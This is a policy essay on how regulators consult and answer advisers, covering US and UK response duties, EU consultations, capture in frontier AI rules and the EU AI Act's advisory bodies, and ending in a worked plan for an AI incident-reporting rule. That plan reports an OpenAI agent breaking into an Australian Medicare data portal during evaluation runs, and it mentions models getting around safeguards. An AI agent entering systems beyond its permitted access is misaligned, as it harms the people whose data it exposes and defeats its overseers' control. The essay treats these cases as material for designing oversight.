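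This duty can protect the public when an agency wants to weaken a rule. In 1981 the US road safety regulator dropped a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that the regulator had not adequately explained its decision, particularly why it had not required airbags instead. But the challengers included a large insurance company, which could afford the case.

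Advice from committees gets less protection. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a formal reply only to the public reports of presidential committees. Within a year of such a report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what the government proposes to do or why it will not act.

The UK has tried several rules for how its financial regulator must respond to its advisory panels. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* originally required the regulator to consider what its consumer and industry panels said and to give a panel written reasons whenever it disagreed. Parliament replaced this duty in 2013. Under *Part 1A The Regulators*, the Financial Conduct Authority must still consider the panels' advice, but it need only publish responses "from time to time", in whatever way it thinks fit.

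| Duty | What requires a reply | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rulemaking | A significant comment from anyone | The public | With the final rule |
| UK, original version | Disagreement with a panel | The panel | No deadline |
| UK, since 2013 | Advice from a panel | The public | From time to time |

The current UK duty is better in one respect, because outsiders can read the replies. But the FCA no longer has to explain each disagreement. In practice, it publishes one document a year that answers the main points in its panels' annual reports. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes response to independent panels’ 2023/24 annual reports* (2025) dates the reply to the 2023/24 reports to 9 January 2025, about nine months after the year ended and too late to help anyone who wanted to argue about a rule the FCA had made in the meantime. The FCA's commitment to the Treasury is firmer,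 since FCA's *Response from the Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) cites a legal duty to answer the Treasury's recommendations every year.

Since August 2023, another provision of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* has required the FCA to include in each public consultation information about any discussions it had with the panels on the subject. The FCA can leave out anything it considers against the public interest to publish. Readers get this information while they can still comment, but the provision doesn't expressly require the FCA to say what the panels advised or why it disagreed.

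There is little evidence that the UK duties change rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA response to CBA Panel’s Interim Annual Report* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the FCA said it was acting on its cost-benefit panel's suggestions, including a review of how it discounts future costs and benefits. In the Smaller Business Practitioner Panel's *Annual Report 2024/25*, the outgoing chair thanked FCA staff for being open to changing their approach after hearing from the panel. Both accounts come from people with a reason to be polite about the arrangement, and the FCA might have made the same changes without a duty to reply.

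A better duty would combine the two main UK versions by requiring the regulator to give reasons whenever it rejected a recommendation, as the original act did, and to publish them by a fixed date.

### Do consultations alert legislators?

Legislators who know that something is wrong can also ask a regulator why it ignored its advisers. Political scientists call a consultation a "fire alarm" when it draws legislators' attention to an agency's plans. But an agency can use a consultation to show how much support it has, which may discourage legislators from interfering.

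In *Who benefits from stakeholder consultations?*, Joosen, Leidorf-Tidå and Busuioc (2026) tested both ideas on 217 draft rules from the EU's three financial authorities between 2014 and 2019. For each draft, they counted how many times the responsible European Parliament committee put the authority on its agenda while Parliament could formally scrutinise the rule. The average was about 1.5.

Scrutiny increased with the number of participants. Having 59 extra respondents was associated with about 37% more hearings, according to a calculation from the published figures. Hearings were also more common when the responses were divided. The mix of participant types had no clear effect, but few consultations were mixed, and the average one would score about 0.82 out of 1 on the concentration index.

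These results favour the fire-alarm theory, except that extra participants made more difference when the comments were positive than when they were negative. Joosen and colleagues suggest that members of Parliament may like to associate themselves with popular proposals.

The measurements are rough. The study counted any hearing that featured the authority, so some hearings may have concerned a different rule. It measured opinion by counting positive and negative words in each authority's own summary of the responses, so an authority that softened its critics' comments would have distorted the data.

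Even if the responsible committee acts when it is alerted to a problem, the people most likely to alert it are those who respond to consultations, and in finance those are mostly companies. A consumer group that never heard about the rule cannot alert the committee. The regulator should therefore send the committee a list of the recommendations it has rejected, including those from small organisations.

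### Rushed consultations at the European Commission

A duty to respond to advice doesn't help people whom the regulator never consults. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that shortcomings in how the Commission had prepared three sets of urgent proposals together amounted to maladministration. The Commission had skipped the impact assessment and public consultation that its own rules normally require for such proposals.

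In the first case, the Commission proposed to reduce companies' duties to report on sustainability and check for harm in their supply chains. It held a two-day "reality check" and workshop with selected participants, mostly industry representatives, and could not explain how it had chosen them. Its earlier events and calls for evidence had covered simplification and reporting more generally.

The second case followed farmers' protests in 2024, some of them violent. The Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations before proposing to relax environmental conditions in EU farm policy. It published its supporting analysis more than nine months after the proposal, when the new law had been in place for seven months.

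In the third case, on migrant smuggling, the supporting analysis also came late, between four and six months after the proposals, although legislators had not yet adopted them.

The Commission replied that its rules on consultation were not legally binding and allowed exceptions in urgent cases. It said companies would soon have had to comply with the sustainability rules, and the farm protests might have escalated. It also said it had consulted only farmers because they could best explain the burdens, and that it already knew broadly what environmental groups thought.

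The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly. But she pointed out that EU courts expect an institution to give reasons when it departs from its published rules. She also found that the Commission had not explained why it couldn't consult other groups in the same time. This seems right, since an official with time to telephone four farming organisations can probably telephone as many environmental ones.

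In February 2026 the Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions, and to try to publish its supporting analysis within three months of a proposal. It agreed to consider clearer criteria for urgency, and in April it listed "political context" among the possible grounds. It also said it would consult on urgent proposals mainly through an early call for evidence, which comes before people can see the options in detail.

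The European Ombudsman closed the cases in June. In her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she called the Commission's reply constructive overall but too general to show whether the problems will stop. She noted that three months may be too long to wait for the analysis. It was too long for the farm law, which legislators adopted in two months. She has also opened an inquiry into the transparency of reality checks (European Ombudsman, *EO express 02/2026*, 2026).

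Her findings are about procedure. They don't show that companies or farmers changed what the Commission proposed, and she did not judge whether the proposals were good policy.

### The cost in time and lawsuits

Some people who want better consultation worry about adding procedures. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2022) warned the Treasury that its proposed reforms could slow the FCA down. It praised the urgent changes the FCA had made early in the Covid-19 pandemic without the usual formal processes. It also pointed out that more scrutiny would mean more work for those who carry it out, including the panel itself.

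A strong duty to respond also gives opponents something to sue over. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the US Supreme Court voted 5–4 to pause a federal plan to limit ozone pollution that crosses state borders, which several states and companies had challenged. The majority thought EPA had probably failed to answer an objection about what would happen if some states dropped out of the plan. The risk of such a ruling gives an agency good reason to spend months answering every comment, and gives opponents' lawyers another reason to submit large numbers of them.

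The duties that require the least work are to publish each piece of advice when it arrives and to attach any minority opinions, because the regulator doesn't have to write anything new. A duty to explain rejected recommendations requires a little more work. If a council makes 60 recommendations a year and the regulator rejects 20, replying to those at three hours each would take 60 hours. Replying separately to 5,000 comments at 15 minutes each would take about 1,250 hours, or around nine months of one official's time. If the regulator has already grouped the comments by argument, it can answer each argument once instead.

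The law can also limit what a court does about a missing reply. A court could order the regulator to reply within 60 days and leave the rule in force meanwhile, unless the omission made a serious difference to the rule. Removing court review would be even less burdensome, but nobody might then be able to make the regulator reply, as is suggested by the cases in which the Ombudsman criticised the Commission but could not make it define urgency.

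In a real emergency, the regulator could act first and publish its replies to the advice within a month. It should also have to reconsider any rule made this way after a year, so that it gains little by calling ordinary business urgent.

### A model response table

In a useful reply, the regulator states its decision, gives a reason that someone could dispute, and identifies any change to the text. "We have noted this comment" does none of these. The entries below are invented and concern a rule requiring landlords to fit carbon monoxide alarms.

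| Advice and source | Decision | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test alarms every year, not only when a tenant moves in (tenants' council) | Accepted | In a sample of 400 homes, 9% of alarms more than three years old did not work. | Section 4 now requires a yearly test. |
| Reduce the required sensor life from 15 years to ten (alarm makers' association) | Accepted | An independent laboratory found no sensor on sale that lasted longer than ten years. | Section 2 now says ten years. |
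| Delay the rule by two years because alarms are scarce (landlords' association) | Partly accepted | Makers' order books, which the regulator's staff checked, suggest that the shortage will last six months. | The rule starts six months later for existing tenancies. The date for new tenancies is unchanged. |
| Include homes without fuel-burning appliances, because gas can enter from next door (three of 11 expert panel members) | Rejected | Officials found four such cases in ten years, and the change would add 2 million homes. | No change. The regulator will review new cases in two years and publish the number. |

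## Who has been heard on frontier AI rules

Critics accuse companies that develop frontier AI of regulatory capture in two opposite ways. Some say the companies persuade governments to weaken or drop rules. Others say the largest developers welcome safety rules because the rules burden smaller rivals and the makers of open models, which anyone can download and run. A consultation needs more people who speak for the public if the first group is right, and also more small developers if the second is.

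### The two claims

The first claim rests on unequal stakes and knowledge. Suppose a model would earn $500 million a month and a testing rule delays it by three months. The developer stands to lose $1.5 billion, so it has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while the people whom the tests might save from a cyberattack don't know that they would be among the victims. The regulator also needs the developer's help to understand the model. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, add that people move between government and companies. They mention Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, who became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral.

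*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues the opposite, that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public from AI may expose the public to capture by the dominant companies. Policymakers who know little about a fast-moving technology ask those who know more, and in AI these are mostly the largest companies.

Large developers can gain from a strict rule because much of the cost of complying is the same for every company. If testing and reporting cost $10 million per model, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, and one with $50 million spends 20%. Strict rules can also be harder on developers of open models, who can't recall a model or watch how people use it once it has been downloaded. A rule requiring either would be impossible for them to follow, but routine for a company that runs its model on its own servers. A large developer could therefore support a strict rule out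 of sincere concern for safety and still profit from it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry, and a central AI regulator would give them all someone to lobby. The paper argues against having such a regulator on these grounds, although the same groups could lobby a legislature instead. The risk of capture by these groups is a good reason for an auditor to count business outside the AI industry separately.

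Both claims can be true of the same company, which might ask for a later deadline for itself and a licence requirement for everyone. A request to narrow all developers' duties fits the first claim, and a request to extend duties to smaller or open models fits the second. Most of the European evidence below concerns requests of the first kind, but much of it comes from campaigners who were looking for such requests.

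### What interviews and news reports can show

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American rules. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The table shows how many experts named each channel of influence.

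| Channel | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over research) | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers measure expert opinion rather than what works. Fifteen people may have named agenda-setting because it is powerful, or because they had all read the same articles about it. They might never hear of a private meeting that changed a rule. The interviews also predate most of the events in the rest of this section. Still, the most common answer is a problem for anyone who relies on open calls, because agenda-setting is over before a call begins. Wei and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards, along with independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society.

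Birhane and colleagues studied regulatory capture through news coverage. Seven experts discussed news reports every week for more than ten months, and the team also drew on research into tobacco, oil and drug companies. They identified 27 patterns of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. Two people then coded each of 100 news articles and found 249 instances.

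The team took 25 of the articles from a collection its experts had built by picking articles about capture. It found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025.

| | Experts' collection | Reuters sample |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture patterns | 79 | 170 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
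| Articles that mention officials moving to or from companies | 24% | 5% |

Lobbying is common in the first column because people interested in lobbying chose the articles. It is rare in the second, perhaps because most lobbying never makes the news. Neither figure measures how much lobbying takes place.

The coding was also difficult. Before discussing their differences, the two coders marked exactly the same patterns in only 21 of the 100 articles and had no patterns in common in 35. They then agreed on a final version, which removes simple mistakes but may also favor the more confident coder's judgments.

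A bigger problem is that the 27 patterns cover too much. They include ignoring existing law, so a breach of copyright counts as capture even though the company has not changed any rule. The researchers also treat "regulation stifles innovation" as a narrative that companies and governments use to justify capture, and they found it in 16 of the articles. But some regulations do stifle innovation, and a company helps the regulator if it can prove that one does. Many of these instances would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

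Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their list is more useful as a set of patterns to look for. One pattern is large companies organising small ones to oppose a policy. Regulators who reserve consultation seats for start-ups to address the second claim should therefore ask who else funds them.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice spells out what those duties involve. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate, so signing it is a convenient way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

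According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), drafting of the code began in September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and academia. They worked in four groups chaired by experts chosen by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Participants could comment at each meeting or in writing within two weeks. The Commission says it also invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, because the code was mainly addressed to providers.

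Campaigners thought these workshops favoured the companies too much. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, draws on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders to argue that large technology companies had structural advantages from early on. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* summarises the Observatory's complaint that civil society groups could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform. Nemitz and Oueslati objected instead that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Late access is especially valuable because nobody else has time to reply.

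Euronews (2025) reported that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone involved had equal chances to contribute and used the same channels. The claim of equal chances and shared channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of separate workshops for model providers. The complaint about emojis needs qualifying, because participants could also send written comments. But they had only two weeks, which is very little time for a small charity to analyse a technical draft. EU agencies' consultations in 2013 and 2014 stayed open for 80 days on average.

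Separate workshops can be justified, because a developer can use them to explain what a test costs or describe a security weakness that it would not mention in front of 1,000 people. Other participants need to know roughly what the companies said so that they can dispute it. A published summary of each workshop, without the trade secrets, would make that possible.

The third draft of the code, published in March 2025, no longer required developers to assess certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the AI Act complained that assessing these risks was suddenly "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner responsible, also argued that the draft confused the criteria for deciding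 which models are covered with the risks that those models pose.

The drafters made the change because they thought the companies building products on a general-purpose model should be responsible for violations of rights, since people use the model in many ways that its developer knows nothing about. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the final text as an attempt at compromise. The list of risks that every developer must assess still leaves out fundamental rights, but developers must also draw up their own list of other risks that could be systemic.

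People on both sides agree that the companies gained something. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, as saying that "model providers obtained important concessions". He also thought that members of Parliament had secured important provisions on rights and copyright. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* says that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than the initial version did, but Google was still concerned that the code would slow the use of AI in Europe.

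This is fairly good evidence that the code moved toward industry's position, because the two statements come from people with opposite interests, but it does not establish whether the companies caused the shift. The US government also opposed the code, and the Commission had its own plans to cut regulation to improve competitiveness. The partial return of fundamental rights suggests that the companies' critics had some influence too. An auditor would still have to compare the successive drafts and apply Carpenter and Moss's test before calling the result capture.

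Unlike consumer groups, the companies could threaten not to sign the voluntary code, and no change to the workshops would have removed that advantage. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. A voluntary code achieves little if the leading developers refuse to sign it, so the drafters had to care more about their objections than about anyone else's. Companies have less leverage of this kind over a binding rule, because they must obey it.

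Private standards bodies write the technical standards that supply some of the AI Act's detail. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that decisions about bias and fairness are political and that experts from technology companies dominate the committees that make them. It classed 55% of the main committee's 143 members as coming from business, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). Some of these classifications may be wrong, because the campaigners relied on interviews with just over ten people, social media profiles and public documents. The business share was higher in the EU's open calls, at 72% of participations.

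### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act also created a permanent advisory forum for outside interests. Article 67 requires the forum's membership to be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial half, between small and medium-sized companies and others. The second requirement addresses the fear that large developers will write rules for their smaller rivals.

The call for members of the Advisory Forum closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, and they first met on 19 June. In an open letter that April, ECNL (2026), a group that works on the law affecting civil society, and other signatories complained that the AI Office had not told them when the Forum would start. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) points out that during the delay the EU was working on guidelines for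 high-risk AI systems and amendments to the Act, without organised advice from the people the Forum was meant to include.

The European Commission chose 174 members for the EU's advisory body on the AI Act from more than 700 applicants. Five public agencies and standards bodies, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, hold additional permanent seats. The 174 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, a report by the Czech news site Lupa.cz. Industry associations such as DigitalEurope and the German federation BDI also have seats, so a company can be represented both directly and through its association.

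ECNL counted 36 members registered as non-profits.

| | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registered non-profits | 36 | 21% |
| Everyone else | 138 | 79% |
| **Total** | **174** | **100%** |

ECNL concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that focus on rights and the public interest. The share might be lower, since an industry association can register as a non-profit. But the other 138 members include universities and research institutes, which count as non-commercial in the balance that the Act requires. An equal split would give each side 87 seats. If all 36 non-profits are non-commercial, the Forum is balanced only if at least 51 of the other members are too.

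With four types of member (non-profits, academics, small companies and large companies), the concentration index could therefore range from 0.25, if the 138 were evenly divided among the last three types, to 0.67, if they were all of one of those types. The Commission lists the members in its public register of expert groups, so an auditor could find the actual figure by classifying each one.

Even the 21% is well above the 5% of participations that came from non-business interests in the EU agencies' open calls, and it matches the higher of the two estimates for those agencies' committees. But seats bring only access, and at a six-hour meeting, 174 members would have about two minutes each. Much of the work will probably happen in subgroups, where members with more staff can do more of the drafting, as they did on the EU's financial councils.

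At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two-year terms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which works on digital rights, represents the non-commercial members. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese data analytics company, represents the commercial members. Having these co-chairs is better than having a chair from the regulator. The choice of Starkdata also means no frontier developer leads the commercial side.

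The Forum's main weakness is that it waits to be asked for advice. *Article 67* provides for it to give opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It requires the Forum to publish an annual report but does not require the Commission to respond to the Forum's advice. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office presented the subjects on which it wanted advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents. Both topics are sensible, but if the Forum thinks the AI Office is neglecting something more urgent, its members will have to find another way to say so, perhaps through the annual report.

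The companies that signed the code of practice also have their own taskforce, which has discussed the code's chapters on safety and copyright. It has met at least four times, while the whole Forum has met twice. Meetings about applying a rule can matter as much as meetings about writing it, so an audit of the code should count both.

### The Scientific Panel

The AI Office gets technical advice on general-purpose models from a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, whom the Commission appointed at the same time as the Forum. The panel's rules resemble those of a good American drug panel. The European Commission (2025) asked applicants to declare any interest, including those of close relatives, that might compromise their independence or reasonably be seen to do so. Members serve in a personal capacity and cannot send a substitute. The Commission publishes their declarations, which they must update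 when their circumstances change.

The European Commission says that most members come from academia and the rest from public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society. None of these categories includes employees of the regulated companies. No more than three members may come from any one country. Judging by the published list, 47 of the 60 are nationals of EU countries and two are American, although many of the leading developers are American.

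Independence from the regulated companies is harder to achieve in AI than in medicine, because an expert on frontier models may have worked at one of them or may work for an organisation that is paid to test their products. Publishing advisory members' declarations of interest is a reasonable compromise if members also take no part in decisions about companies they have recently worked for.

Unlike the Forum, the panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. It also advises on which models to classify as posing systemic risk and how to evaluate them. In October 2026 it held a special meeting on model monitoring, AI that improves itself, and incidents in which people had lost control of models. Its second regular meeting was on 23 November. The next day, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.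 The timing is consistent with the panel having prompted the questions, but does not show that it did.

| | Code of practice | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | About 1,000 participants, with independent experts as chairs | 174 members and five permanent ones | 60 experts |
| Position of frontier developers | Took part and had separate workshops | Have seats | Have no seats |
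| Role | Experts drafted the text after hearing participants | Advises on request | Advises and can raise alerts |
| Main weakness | Companies could threaten not to sign | Depends on others to ask | Cannot speak for the people affected |

Nobody on the panel represents consumers or workers, and technical experts have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. The Forum could consider that question if the Commission or the AI Board asks it to. None of the three arrangements reserves a place for citizens chosen by lot.

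### Comments on AI rules in the United States

The most detailed evidence on who responds to open calls for comment on AI comes from the United States. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 40 calls by ten federal agencies, all of which led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The calls drew 13,698 comments. The researchers excluded short comments, most of them from individuals, and duplicates from mass campaigns, then analysed the remaining 2,664.

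Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, or 27%. This looks much lower than their share in the EU agencies' consultations, but the researchers counted trade associations separately. Many of the calls for comment were also requests for general information, which tend to attract a wider range of people than consultations on the details of an existing law.

The researchers wanted to know whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, as Wagner's theory of information capture suggests. They used software to find every source each comment cited. The figures below are calculated from their estimates and give the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length.

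| Commenter | Citations |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Companies cited mostly websites, while trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as companies did. This suggests that companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal argument.

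Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. They also note that companies cite little even though the industry often calls for evidence-based policy. That criticism is fair, but the conclusion about capture goes somewhat further than the data. Wagner's theory is about volume, and the researchers removed the difference she worried about by comparing comments of equal length. They also left out any attachments after the first. A company's most valuable information may be the results of its own tests, which it can report without citing anyone.

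Citations can also mislead when commenters cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters whose self-citations the researchers examined, 38 made 55% of the self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review. A regulator who sees the same claim in five comments should check whether all five lead back to one author.

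The study did not test whether any comment changed a rule, partly because many of these calls for comment have not yet led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite separate research on 854 federal rules of all kinds, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also note that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, media and congressional testimony. Counting comments could therefore make the process look more balanced than it is.

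### Australia and the UK

Calls for comment on AI can attract a fairly wide range of respondents. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared how governments in three countries asked for comments on AI. In Australia, respondents included 161 individuals (36%), 106 companies (24%), and 65 non-profits and charities (14%). That is about six non-profits for every ten companies, compared with fewer than one non-business participation for every ten by business in the EU agencies' consultations.

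The mix varied a good deal among the three countries. The paper attributes this to differences in how each government publicised and designed its consultation and in what worried people there about AI. A general question about AI is easier to answer than one about bank capital, so a regulator should not expect the same response when it asks how many hours of testing a developer must do before releasing a model. Even when many people take part, the government's summary may not reflect what they said, as in Canada's consultation.

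Evidence from the UK is more limited. Birhane and colleagues report that the government has delayed its AI bill and cite a survey in which 72% of people said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. General support for regulation is weak evidence of support for any particular bill, and governments delay bills for many reasons.

The same researchers found ten cases in their news articles of people moving between government and companies, with six in the US, three in the UK and one in France. In four of these cases, two in the US and two in the UK, an official held a stake in a company while in office. News coverage is too uneven for these numbers to show which country has the bigger problem. A list of consultation responses would not show a minister's shares, so an audit also needs officials' declarations of interest and records of their meetings.

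## A worked consultation plan for a frontier AI rule

Suppose a regulator has to write a rule on how frontier AI developers report serious incidents. The regulator, its council, its timetable and its prices are imaginary, but the task is real. In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to report incidents rapidly. The law firm Piper Alderman, in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), lists what the government had not yet decided, including which companies the duty covers, what counts as an incident, how fast a company must report one, and whether officials may use the report against the company that sent it.

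A recent case shows how much the details matter. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August and emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in.

Californian law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August at the latest, if the break-in qualified as an incident. The 54 days before 12 August might not have counted towards the deadline. The regulator would miss this if it asked only whether 15 days was reasonable, so it should also ask when the 15 days start and how hard a developer must look for incidents.

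### Matching questions to forms of consultation

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) breaks the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident it covers, whether harm must have occurred, how to enforce reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The regulator turns these choices into questions and sends each one to the people best placed to answer it.

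| Question | Kind | Form of consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer's records show which agent took an action? | Technical | Expert panel |
| Which records would an investigator need, and for how long? | Technical | Expert panel |
| How many events last year would each definition have covered? | Practical | Formal request to developers, with an independent check |
| Could a developer with 30 employees comply? | Practical | Open call |
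| Who will read a report that arrives at night? | Practical | Public authorities on the council |
| How serious must a near miss be before a company has to report it? | Value-laden | Citizens' panel |
| Should a company that reports promptly avoid a penalty? | Value-laden | Citizens' panel, then the council |

The question about night-time reports comes from the Australian case. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear about it until nine days after it arrived. A shorter deadline for the company would not have prevented these delays.

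Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that a British parliamentary committee recently proposed a similar division of labour, in which ministers would decide which risks society accepts, the government's AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the result. In the worked plan, the citizens' panel advises on acceptable risk, but whoever has legal authority still makes the decision.

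To give the panel something definite to discuss, staff and experts prepare three versions of the rule.

- The narrow version covers only events that caused serious harm.
- The middle version adds near misses in which a model entered an outside system without permission, including during training, testing and internal use.
- The broad version adds every case in which a model got around a safeguard.

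The narrow version might not have covered the Medicare break-in, since OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or deleted data. The middle version would have covered it. It also follows two recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, to make reporting compulsory for near misses and for incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The broad version might produce more reports than anyone could read. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If one run in a million met the definition, every billion runs would generate 1,000 reports. Only developers can say what the true rate is, so the regulator needs their help to choose a workable definition.

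### A 36-week timeline

| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The regulator publishes an options paper, starts its contact log and invites people drawn by lot to join the citizens' panel. |
| 4–9 | The first open call asks about the options. Developers search their records for past incidents. |
| 8–13 | The expert panel answers the technical questions and estimates the costs and benefits of the three versions. |
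| 14–15 | Forty citizens meet over two weekends and choose a version or ask for a fourth. |
| 16–18 | Staff write the draft. The council sees it in week 17. |
| 19–28 | The second open call asks for comments on the draft. |
| 29–32 | Staff group the replies by argument. The council debates them and votes on its advice. |
| 33–35 | Staff revise the rule and write a response to each recommendation. |
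| 36 | The regulator publishes the final rule with its responses. |

The council and the experts must be in place before week 1. If a regulator starts recruiting them when it starts drafting, it will probably finish the draft before they are appointed. The European Commission opened its call for members of the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 16 June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. That took 50 weeks, 14 weeks longer than this entire plan.

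The timetable has little slack. If the experts need three more weeks, the regulator should publish the rule three weeks late rather than shorten the second open call. Small organisations have the most trouble with short deadlines, and they will not have caused the delay.

### The council and its votes

The council has 20 members and needs 12 votes to adopt a recommendation, so any nine members can block one. Four seats go to regulated developers. Three go to other businesses: an insurer, a cybersecurity company and a developer too small for the rule to cover. Six go to civil-society and affected groups, such as a patients' association, a trade union and volunteers who maintain open-source software. The other seats go to five independent experts and two public authorities.

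The advisory group's membership looks very even, with a concentration index (HHI) of 0.225, close to the minimum of 0.20. The seven business members would need two more votes to block advice, so the other 13 can adopt it without them.

Suppose two of the civil-society members and two of the experts depend on money from developers. The second column counts their seats as developer seats.

| | By organisation | Counting developer money |
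|---|---|---|
| Regulated developers | 4 | 8 |
| Other businesses | 3 | 3 |
| Civil-society and affected groups | 6 | 4 |
| Independent experts | 5 | 3 |
| Public authorities | 2 | 2 |
| **HHI** | **0.225** | **0.255** |
| Votes held by business and members tied to developers | 7 | 11 |
| Votes held by everyone else | 13 | 9 |

The number of seats tied to developers has doubled, but the index has barely moved because the smaller shares of civil society and experts almost cancel the effect of developers' larger share. Voting power has changed far more. Developers, the members who depend on them and the other businesses now hold 11 votes, one short of the number needed to adopt advice but enough to block it, so the remaining members can no longer adopt anything without them.

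This is a worst case because it assumes all 11 vote together. An insurer may want more reporting than a developer does, and the studies of American drug panels found that financial ties shifted members' votes modestly on average. Still, two hidden ties would be enough to give business a potential block, and a regulator that checks only the index, or only members' job titles, would not notice.

The regulator therefore has to know who funds every member, including those who represent charities and universities. The form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) is a good model. Applicants must declare jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and advisory roles from the past five years, along with research support that they or their institution received. The question about institutions matters in AI because a professor may take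 no company money while another laboratory at the same university depends on it. For this council, the regulator should add a question about grants from foundations that a developer or its owners control.

Once the regulator has the declarations, it should publish both columns of the table and state how many votes the tied members hold. If the tied members and the businesses together hold at least nine votes, the regulator should replace a tied member with someone independent. Raising the number of votes needed to adopt advice would make blocking easier, and lowering it to 11 would let this group adopt advice on its own. In the meantime, publishing minority opinions lets the regulator still read and follow recommendations that the council blocked.

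### Paying the members who need it

The regulator pays the 11 civil-society members and experts €600 a day for 20 days each, or €132,000 in total. Five days are for meetings, and the other 15 are for reading, drafting and, for the civil-society members, consulting their own organisations. Company staff and officials already have salaries for this work.

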